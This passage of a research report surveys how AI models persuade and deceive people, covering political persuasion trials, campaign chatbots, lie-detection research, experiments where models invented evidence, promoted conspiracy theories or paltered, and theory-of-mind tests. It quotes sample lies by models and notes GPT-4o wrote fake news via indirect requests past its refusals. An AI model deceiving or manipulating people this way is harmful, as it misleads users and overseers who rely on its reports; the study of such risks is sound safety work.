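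Their conclusion is mostly compatible with the 2025 study. A model's capability depends on its post-training as well as its size, and Hackenburg and Tappin's team found that larger models persuade better than smaller ones with the same post-training. Newer models could be more persuasive mainly because developers have improved their post-training.

The evidence that greater capability makes AI more persuasive is fairly weak. Chen, Kalla and Le compared new models with results from older ones, and many things had changed in between. In their own experiments, persuasiveness didn't follow capability closely. They point out that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a broad exam of expert knowledge, yet Grok was the least persuasive model overall and Claude the most. The comparison with campaign videos is also uneven, since the AI typically wrote over 600 words in a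 conversation, while the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

The two studies conflict on whether telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le used identical wording and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help most models slightly in August, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 to 13 percentage points. Perhaps some newer models already use as many facts as help them persuade.

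On balance, persuasion looks like a skill that improves with general capability but that developers can also improve separately. So a model could be much more persuasive than its other abilities suggest, although it would still need enough knowledge and fluency to hold a convincing conversation.

### Getting people to act

A deceiver usually wants the victim to do something, such as send money or approve a plan. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, British adults talked for about seven minutes with an AI that promoted one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, they had to visit a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

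Giving information about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points, even though it was one of the best ways to change opinions. Helping people plan how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. The AI won signatures mostly from people who already supported the cause, although it changed opinions mostly among those who didn't.

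With only eight strategies, all with fairly similar effects on signing, a correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing would have been hard to detect. But it is plausible that an AI could get someone to approve a plan without winning an argument if they were already inclined to approve it.

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether deliberate manipulation makes AI more persuasive. They had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The AI always had a hidden goal, such as getting people to choose the riskier of two funds. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. In another, they told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

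The manipulative tactics made surprisingly little difference in the policy conversations. They appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI was told to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't, yet the two versions of the AI were about equally effective, and both beat written information cards. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them or getting people to stake their bonus. On supplements, it was better than both the cards and the other version at reversing people's preferences.

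Manipulation can help, but it depends on the subject. The funds and supplements were invented, so participants had no experience of them to draw on. The tactics were also crude. Most apply emotional or social pressure, and people may notice when they are being frightened or rushed. A calmly stated falsehood gives no such warning, but the experiment didn't test such falsehoods separately. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in almost every comparison, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that use only British or American participants.

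People's beliefs about AI may make it more persuasive. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion with an AI, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person, while others knew it was an AI. Those who knew argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something whose opinion they can't change.

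*Just the Facts* reports a similar lack of resistance on conspiracy beliefs, which people might care about more and defend harder than their views on when to exercise. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. Letting people know that they are talking to an AI, or even that it is meant to change their minds, may not protect them much.

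### The case that experiments exaggerate

All these experiments gave the AI a willing listener. Tadepalli argues that this makes persuasion easier, because people who sign up for a study have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as trustworthy by default. A canvasser, by contrast, first has to get people to listen. Simon is similarly sceptical, as is Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought.

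The best documented of these obstacles is getting people's attention. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people (less than 1%) were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections also struggled to get voters to talk to chatbots. Tadepalli cites an unnamed campaign whose chatbots texted voters and got replies from only 1.7% of them. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 170 to 340 of every 100,000 voters texted. The figures come from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), which describes how campaigns load a language model with approved material and let it hold thousands of text conversations a day. Some campaigns use the bots mainly to find out what voters care about, and others also try to change their minds.

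Another chatbot did no better. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 responded, or about 1%. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting industry expect AI to revolutionize campaigns, while others think political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

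The response rates don't show how many of the people who replied changed their minds. But even a very persuasive chatbot could have almost no effect on an election result if few voters reply to it. If 1.7% of voters replied and the chatbot changed the vote of one in ten of them, which would be an impressive rate, it would change only 17 votes for every 10,000 voters texted.

For the same reason, election results are a poor test of how well AI persuades. Tadepalli points out that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements (a Wesleyan Media Project figure) and that Republicans did about 90% of this spending. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the *Washington Post* reported that the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

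This is reasonable evidence against a huge effect from AI-generated advertising. But polls are wrong for many reasons, and a general swing towards one party could hide a modest effect in the other direction. The evidence also concerns only advertisements, whereas the strongest experimental results come from conversations.

Competing messages may also weaken AI persuasion outside experiments. Tadepalli cites an experiment in which AI talked with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and had effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. In conversations of this kind quoted by The Spokesman-Review, a Trump supporter wrote after talking with a pro-Harris chatbot that Harris was "starting to look really trustworthy", and a voter leaning towards Harris told a pro-Trump chatbot that they should have been more open-minded about Trump.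 If both campaigns had such chatbots and could get voters to use them, many of the effects would cancel out, which an experiment with only one persuader can't show.

Distrust of AI seems to be a bigger obstacle for advertisements than for conversations. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which the foundation of a political consultants' association added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Voters distrusted a video significantly more when it carried a disclaimer. A viewer can dismiss a labelled video at once, whereas the participants in Tomaino's experiments had to keep responding to what the AI wrote.

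We can learn little from older examples. The Social Science Research Council notes that three presidential campaigns used chatbot versions of their candidates in 2024 and that Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania, used an AI to phone voters. All four candidates lost, but the presidential candidates included Francis Suarez and Dean Phillips, who had little chance anyway.

Governments and propagandists have done no better, as far as anyone can see. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations it covered scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. Many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, these are only the operations that OpenAI caught, and successful ones are less likely to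 be caught because avoiding detection is part of succeeding. The first report also dates from 2024, when models were much weaker.

### People who already talk to an AI

The evidence from campaigns mostly concerns bots that approach strangers. It is much less informative about people who already talk to an AI every day, because they start the conversations themselves and have some reason to value the answers.

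The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who asked Claude for help before the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two and was torn between the incumbent, Karen Bass, and Nithya Raman. Claude linked to voter guides and described each race in detail, then advised her to vote for Bass. Nothing suggests that Claude was trying to mislead her, but if it had been, it would have had an advantage over the texting campaigns because she wanted its advice, unlike the voters they contacted.

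Campaigns have noticed this opportunity. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that urged campaigns to influence chatbots' answers by making candidates' positions clearer online. The study also found that chatbots frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. A campaign that follows this advice can try to shape what people hear from the chatbot they already use, without having to persuade them to talk to its own.

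Chen, Kalla and Le worry that someone could gain control of an AI that many people rely on for political information. No model in their August experiment refused to argue for its assigned side, so refusals would not have been much of an obstacle to such a person. According to the commentary on Huxiu, even a small influence in each conversation could add up if people come to use a single AI for search, shopping and politics. Its writer adds that people have often exaggerated the power of new media.

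Regular use could also make people harder to fool. Someone who talks to an AI every day has many chances to catch its mistakes, and a model that often misled its users would risk losing their trust. A texting bot that contacts a voter only once doesn't face that risk. The danger is greater if an AI is honest almost all the time and misleads people only when it matters, because its usual accuracy would give users and overseers good reason to believe it.

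## Writing falsehoods that people believe

A language model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one because its first stage of training only teaches it to predict each next word from the words before it. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of a passage, training adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The formula does not depend on whether the text is true. Models learn many facts this way, because people write "Paris is the capital of France" far more often than the alternatives. But a false sentence also becomes likely if the text before it calls for one, for example by instructing the model to argue for a wrong answer. Post-training can then make a model more truthful or, as with GPT-4o, less truthful.

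Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people and AI models try to talk quiz takers into right or wrong answers. One question was whether Darwin made his scientific voyage on the Beagle. A human persuader arguing for the wrong answer claimed that Darwin sailed on the Terrier, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet claimed that the ship was HMS Endeavour, and that people mix the two up because Darwin wrote about beagles in his research. In another conversation, Claude claimed that Martin Luther's first name was Luther. When the quiz taker asked which documents showed this, Claude cited the registry of the Augustinian monastery in Erfurt, which supposedly listed him as "Brother Luther".

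The human's lie is funnier, but Claude's are better made. In its first lie, Claude explains away the listener's reason for doubt, and in its second, it gives a specific source when asked. People often take hesitation, vagueness and inconsistency as signs of lying, and Claude's lies show little of any of them. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) looked for such signs in GPT-3, a much older model, and found that its honest and deceptive explanations didn't differ measurably in length, tone, reading level or subjectivity.

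Jones and Bergen point out that lying also carries social, emotional and reputational risks for people, so a person may give up on a weak or immoral argument under pressure that has no such effect on a model.

A false sentence can look the same whether the AI made a mistake, followed an instruction or pursued a goal. Jones and Bergen describe three ways a model can produce deceptive text: it can imitate examples in its training data, developers can reward it (perhaps by accident) for misleading people, or a user can ask it to deceive. In most of the experiments below, the model was asked to deceive, so the results show how well AI can deceive people but not whether it would do so unasked.

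### How well people detect lies

People are also poor at detecting lies from other people. *In their own words*, a paper on fraud victims, summarises the meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo that gives the standard figure. Across 206 studies, 24,483 people judged whether statements were lies or truths, without training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

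The gap arises because people tend to believe what they hear. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports that people judged about 57% of the statements to be true. Someone with this tendency will recognise more truths and miss more lies, even if they can't tell the two apart.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that police officers, judges and psychiatrists did no better than novices, with both groups averaging between 53% and 55% accuracy. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* objects to treating 54% as complete failure, since it is reliably better than chance (an effect size of d = 0.41). That is a fair point about psychology, but such accuracy is little help to someone who has to decide whether one particular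 report is honest.

Lies are hard to detect partly because liars show few signs of lying. *Deceptively simple … The "deception-general" ability* describes a review of 158 possible cues, in which even those that predicted lying, such as vocal pitch, did so too weakly to be useful. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* concludes that researchers have found no reliable non-verbal cue.

Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. This lets them judge most messages correctly without any skill at detecting lies, provided most messages are honest. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) explains that people in this state believe honest messages and lies alike, so their accuracy depends on how many of the messages are honest.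 If 95 of every 100 messages are true, someone who believes them all is right 95% of the time but wrong about every lie.

Written text hides a liar's face and voice, but the reader loses little because those cues barely help people detect lies. Levine argues that careful thought improves accuracy when the message itself contains evidence of the lie, for example because it conflicts with something the listener knows. A model trained on a wide range of text should be good at avoiding such conflicts, or at explaining them away as Claude did with the Beagle.

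### Claude and DeepSeek against paid persuaders

Liu and colleagues' quiz is one of the cleanest tests of deception because most of its questions had known answers. In February 2025, 1,242 Americans took part online, 354 as persuaders and 888 as quiz takers. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. The researchers randomly assigned 180 quiz takers to work alone, 354 to chat with a human persuader, and 354 to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

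The quiz had three kinds of questions. Some were true-or-false trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. The persuaders saw recent trends for the forecasting questions instead of an answer.

For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful. They had at least two minutes to chat about each question and at most three to answer it.

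Everyone earned £5. The 50 most successful persuaders got another £10, as did the most accurate quiz takers. A one-in-seven chance of £10 gave both sides a modest incentive to try. The human baseline was ordinary people who weren't selected for talent and hadn't prepared.

The table shows the share of questions that quiz takers answered correctly. It includes a follow-up study with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model.

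| Persuader | Quiz takers working alone | With truthful persuasion | With deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers, about twice as much as the human persuaders did (7.8 points). It raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers, compared with 7.8 points for the humans.

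The researchers also measured compliance, or how often people chose the answer the persuader wanted. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. These figures overstate how well the deception worked, and the fall in accuracy is a better measure, because people working alone also got about 30% of the questions wrong.

DeepSeek misled people more often than humans did, with 34.7% compliance against 28.2% on the question types both studies used, but it did not differ measurably from humans in truthful persuasion. Claude had a small lead in truthful persuasion, which was no longer significant when the researchers removed 12 questions that more than 90% of people could answer alone. The AI advantage is therefore firmer for deception than for truthful persuasion, perhaps because the human persuaders had already got people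 to accept around nine in ten right answers, leaving little room to do better.

The DeepSeek comparison is weaker evidence. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first study, and the two groups may have differed in ways that random assignment would have evened out. The follow-up also replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories.

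Liu and colleagues suggest that AI gains from sounding certain. They counted "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely", and estimated their contribution by multiplying two numbers. Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than humans did, and each extra one per 100 words went with 10.4 points more compliance:

0.15 × 10.4 ≈ 1.5 points

That is about a fifth of Claude's overall 7.6-point lead. The humans also hedged more, with words such as "maybe", but hedging didn't predict compliance.

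Maximizers are a plausible part of the explanation, but probably not a large one. Nobody randomly varied how many were used, so they may only correlate with whatever made the writing persuasive. Length could be another factor, since Claude wrote about 70 words per question while humans wrote 14. DeepSeek also used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

Confidence can also backfire. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its success fell by roughly a point with each question while theirs stayed steady. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had seen it push an answer they were sure was wrong, their compliance on other questions fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, a drop that did not occur with human persuaders.

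Of Claude's partners, 91% recognised it as an AI, so its success had little to do with passing for a person. Its instructions made lying easy by describing the quiz as a game the partner had consented to. Both AI models date from late 2024 and are far behind current ones.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Most people care little about quiz answers and may give them up easily. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested beliefs that people had thought about before. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to chat with an AI, which argued either for or against the theory.

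The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed the safeguards. It raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one, but the difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. One participant began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI described "classified documents" and laboratory findings of barium and strontium in the air, and the participant ended 99% confident.

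The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place, but they made almost no difference. The model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points. In both experiments, people whose theory the AI promoted rated its arguments as stronger, and trusted AI more afterward, than people whose theory it argued against.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Three of them mostly did as they were told:

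| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims when promoting | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception. It tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. After talking with it, people's belief in their theory fell by 14 points. Safeguards can therefore work in a very capable model, but developers have to build them in, and three of the four developers had not done so.

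Of the three compliant models, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits earlier work. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among messages with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

The third experiment shows how an AI can mislead people without saying much that is false. Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to promote the conspiracy theory, often because it began arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it was 64% as effective as before. The instruction didn't make it less effective at arguing against conspiracy theories.

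The effect that remained seems to come from paltering, or misleading people with true statements. In the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments, even though a claim-by-claim check would find little to object to.

Corrections more than reversed the AI's effect on belief. After the first experiment, participants learned that the AI might have lied to them, and a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it was before the experiment. But conditions were ideal, because the correction came immediately and the second AI could see the whole conversation, including the first one's secret instructions. Victims of real deception rarely get that kind of correction. For ethical reasons, the researchers couldn't leave people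 misled to see how long the false belief would last.

The experiments had no group that chatted about something neutral, so the changes in belief may include a little drift. Conspiracy theories are also only a stand-in for falsehoods. One theory that participants chose, that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, may be true.

### AI-written and human-written falsehoods

Most people encounter falsehoods in things they read, where they can't ask questions. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) recounts older research in which evaluators often couldn't tell GPT-3's text from human writing, though this doesn't show whether they would believe it. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) tested belief more directly by asking people how much they trusted fake news articles on climate change, gender and vaccines. Overall, they trusted AI-written and human-written articles equally, but they trusted the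 AI-written ones more when the articles were against vaccines.

*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) used GPT-4o to write fake stories about South Africa. The model refused direct requests but complied with indirect ones. South Africans were better than other readers at recognising true stories about their country but worse at spotting fake ones. They relied on what they knew about the country, while other readers paid more attention to structure and style.

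This result suggests that expertise may not protect people, because a false story can fit what a reader knows, and that knowledge then makes the story more believable. The style did contain some clues in this case, since the true stories were generally easier to read and more positive in tone, but a newer model told to match the style of real news might well remove those clues. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

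In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), AI-written false claims were rated less believable than similar claims that fact-checkers had examined. Even the AI's best group scored 0.19 points lower on a seven-point scale. However, the readers were AI simulations, so this is weak evidence about what people would believe.

Danry and colleagues studied false explanations of why something is true or false. They showed 1,192 Americans news headlines or trivia statements, followed by an AI's verdict. Some people saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also got a reason. Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points on a five-point scale, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrong verdicts alone lowered belief in true headlines by 1.72 points, and adding a deceptive explanation lowered it by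 another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers suggest this is because false explanations are more novel or emotional. Another possibility is that people already leaned towards the right answer, so honest explanations had less room to change their ratings. At least one of the trivia questions was also mislabelled. In an example in the paper, the statement that an aircraft's black box is black is labelled true, and the explanation that it is bright orange is labelled deceptive, but black boxes are orange.

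The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3 and the team selected the model's better explanations. But it identified a weakness that people could exploit. Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when their reasons, even if true, didn't support the conclusion. Newer models reason much better than GPT-3, so they should make that mistake less often.

### Whether truth has an advantage

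A liar has to invent evidence, but is therefore free to choose whatever would suit the listener best. This freedom may offset the advantages of honest persuaders, who have real evidence to draw on and can expose a liar's false claims by checking them.

In the conspiracy experiments, truth had no advantage on average. Claude, Gemini and Grok shifted belief by about 20 points in the intended direction, whether they argued for a theory or against it. But large shifts were more common when the AI argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people in that condition moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% when the AI argued for the theory.

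Arguing for the truth also affected what people were willing to say publicly more than arguing for falsehoods did. In the fourth experiment, the researchers asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Talking with an AI that argued against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. No model that promoted a theory raised that share by more than 9 points, and those increases could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful with their reputations than with their private beliefs. That caution would slow the spread of a falsehood, but it would not protect an overseer whom an AI is misleading in private.

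In the quiz, Claude's truthful persuasion was clearly more effective than its deceptive persuasion, relative to how many answers each could change. People working alone answered 70% of the questions correctly, so there were many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, which was about 22% of the right answers people would otherwise have given (70.2 points). Truthful persuasion raised accuracy by a smaller 12.2 points, but this was about 41% of the errors they would otherwise have made (29.8 points). Truthful persuasion presumably did better because many quiz takers knew the answer.

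In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly. Participants answered 30 tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was right.

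Truth had no measurable advantage when people were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, the AI persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% of the time when it argued for a true one. When people were confident and hadn't yet seen how reliable the AI was, it succeeded 84% of the time with true answers and 57% with false ones. That difference appeared only in conversations. When the AI stated an answer without giving reasons, people accepted true and false answers about equally often, so having to argue for a false answer seems to help people notice that it is false. Some false answers were hard even for an AI to defend, and the researchers later dropped the six questions on which it had conceded most often.

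But the advantage for truth did not always protect people from being misled. In the third experiment, the last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI still talked 42% of participants out of their answer.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with ordinary people as advisers. On the last question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones. Arguing for a falsehood thus seems to have lowered the humans' success rate by about twice as much as GPT-5's, although the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

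Humans did worst, at 26%, when they argued for a wrong answer after picking the right one themselves. They may be bad at defending what they don't believe. The questions they got right may also have been ones on which other people were harder to fool.

The point about checking holds only if someone checks. Jones and colleagues told some participants the right answer after each conversation and gave others no feedback. Those without feedback were no warier of an AI that had been wrong four times in a row than of one that had been right every time. In the first two experiments, the consistently wrong AI won its fifth argument 89% of the time without feedback and 61% of the time with it. In the third, where participants began confident, the figures were 48% and 21%.

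Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became more sceptical even though nobody marked their answers, probably because they already knew some of the correct ones. An overseer has the same protection when they know the subject. Otherwise they need feedback, and how soon they get it depends on the claim. They can find out within minutes whether a program runs, but they may wait months to learn whether an AI's assessment of its successor was right.

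People who notice a falsehood may still be unable to tell whether it was a mistake or a lie. In the first experiment, participants who got feedback could tell that the consistently wrong AI was unreliable. On seven-point scales, they rated the likelihood that the AI had made mistakes at 5.7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. An overseer who catches an AI in a false statement may have just as much trouble telling which it was.

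## Working out what other people believe and intend

A lie works only if it fits what the victim already believes. The contractor's story about damp grout would fail if the client had seen the torn layer behind the tiles. To deceive her, he has to work out what she has seen, what she would conclude from what he tells her, and what she would do next. He also has to keep track of her beliefs separately from his own, because he knows about the tear and she doesn't.

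A deceiver can sometimes manage without theory of mind. A fraudster who sends one message to a million people doesn't need to know what any of them believes, because a few will happen to be expecting a parcel or a tax refund. Someone who has to deceive one particular person can't count on the message happening to match what that person expects.

### How the tests work

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief task, in which the test-taker must predict how someone will act on a belief that the test-taker knows is false. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, somebody moves the marble to a box. The test-taker must then say where Sally will look for it.

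Sally saw the marble go into the basket, didn't see it moved to the box, and hasn't been told. She therefore still believes it is in the basket, and since she wants it, she will look there. Young children often say she will look in the box, because they go by what they know rather than what Sally knows.

Another version uses a misleading container. Sam finds a bag that she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and she can't see inside. She reads the label, so she believes the bag contains chocolate. If the bag is made of transparent plastic instead, Sam can see the popcorn, so she believes the bag contains popcorn despite the label. Anyone who has merely learned to answer with whatever is on the label will get this second case wrong.

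Questions become harder when they concern beliefs about beliefs. A question's order is the number of nested minds it involves, so Sally's task is first-order. In a third-order example, Ana, Ben and Cara all see a key in a kitchen drawer. Cara goes out to the garden, and Ben moves the key to a jar while Ana watches. Cara also watches him, through the window. Ana notices Cara, but Ben has his back to the window, so Ana assumes that he hasn't noticed her. In fact, Ben has seen Cara's reflection in the kettle. Does Ana think that Ben believes that Cara knows the key is in the jar?

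| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where is the key? | In the jar |
| Where does Cara think it is? | In the jar, because she saw Ben move it |
| Where does Ben believe Cara thinks it is? | In the jar, because he saw her reflection |
| Where does Ana think Ben believes Cara thinks it is? | In the drawer, because Ana doesn't know about the reflection |

The answer is no. Every simpler question has the answer "in the jar", so anyone who loses track of one of the three minds will get the last question wrong. Deceivers need this kind of reasoning because their victims also think about them. The contractor wants his client to believe his story about the grout and to think that he believes it himself.

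### Early results at human level

Language models began to do well on these tests in 2023. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave them 40 false-belief tasks. To solve a task, a model also had to give correct answers to matching versions in which the character's belief was true. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

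*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people on five kinds of test.

| Test | What it asks | GPT-4 compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | What someone with an outdated belief will do | Equal, both near perfect |
| Irony | Whether a remark means the opposite of what it says | Better |
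| Hinting | What someone wants when they ask indirectly | Better |
| Strange stories | Why someone said something misleading, such as a bluff or a white lie | Better |
| Faux pas | Whether someone who said something hurtful knew that it would hurt | Worse |

In a typical faux pas story, a visitor calls a friend's curtains horrible, and the friend has just bought them. Asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the visitor knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly, which suggests it could make the inference but tended not to commit to it. Llama 2 did better than people on this test because it tended to answer that the speaker hadn't known, even when the story implied otherwise.

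*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with adults at judging whether statements about short stories were true, with statements up to the sixth order. GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near the adult level overall, and GPT-4 did better than adults on the sixth-order statements. Its lead there may be weak evidence of social understanding, since adults who get lost in a sentence about six people's beliefs have probably just reached the limit of their memory.

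### Memorised stories and small changes

Sally and her marble appear in many articles and textbooks, so a language model will have seen the story repeatedly in training and could give the right answer because it recognises it. As Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, a model might also pass on an unfamiliar story just by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them, without understanding that beliefs and desires cause what people do.

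One way to check is to change the story slightly. In *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 the story of the mislabelled bag, but made the bag transparent. The model still predicted that the character would believe the label. This is strong evidence that GPT-3.5 hadn't connected seeing with knowing, but weak evidence about models three years newer.

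A different objection is that models may describe a belief correctly and then fail to use it. In one story from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, unaware that the crisps are mouldy, and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the characters in such stories didn't know about the problem, but it correctly predicted what they would do next only about half the time. It often predicted that they would act on information they didn't have. A deceiver with this weakness would often mispredict what its victim would do, even when it knew what the victim believed.

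In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models still have such gaps. They adapted or invented 46 kinds of theory-of-mind test, with 8,513 multiple-choice questions, and gave them to 22 models in Chinese and English. Llama 2 models from 2023 got 45–55% right, while the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, got more than 80%.

The 22 models averaged 90–100% on most questions from the kinds of test used in earlier AI benchmarks, but below 60% on many questions from newly added kinds. This could be because the models had memorised the familiar tests, or because the new tests are harder.

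Models were weakest at perception, which includes working out what a scene looks like from where someone else is standing. Their median accuracy was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so something about the questions seems to have drawn models towards wrong answers. GPT-5.1 also scored only 62% on the See-Know Task, which involves judging whether someone who hasn't seen a thing can know about it. Children usually master this early, but the model did better on a skill they master later, scoring 96% on questions about people hiding their emotions.

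This matters for deception because a deceiver's plan depends on knowing what the victim has and hasn't seen. But the models were told to answer at once without writing out any reasoning, which probably hurt the newer ones most. The benchmark also has no human scores for comparison, only a record of how often two trained annotators chose the same answer, which ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the test. For stories about second-order false beliefs it was 72%, so people found some of these questions difficult or ambiguous too. GPT-5.1 may have had an advantage because it wrote most of the questions, along with draft answers that people then checked.

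The psychologist Geoff Bird told a 2026 workshop on theory of mind and AI that researchers should abandon inadequate tests, according to the preface to its proceedings, *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues). One reason to agree is that a deceiver has to act while the victim's beliefs change in response, and multiple-choice questions about a finished story don't test that.

### Planting beliefs by moving people and objects

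In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief task. They told the AI what a character should end up believing, rather than asking it what the character believed, and let it arrange events to produce that belief. The characters believed only what they saw. The AI could move people between rooms, move objects, put objects in containers or take them out, and change an object's properties, such as a laptop's charge.

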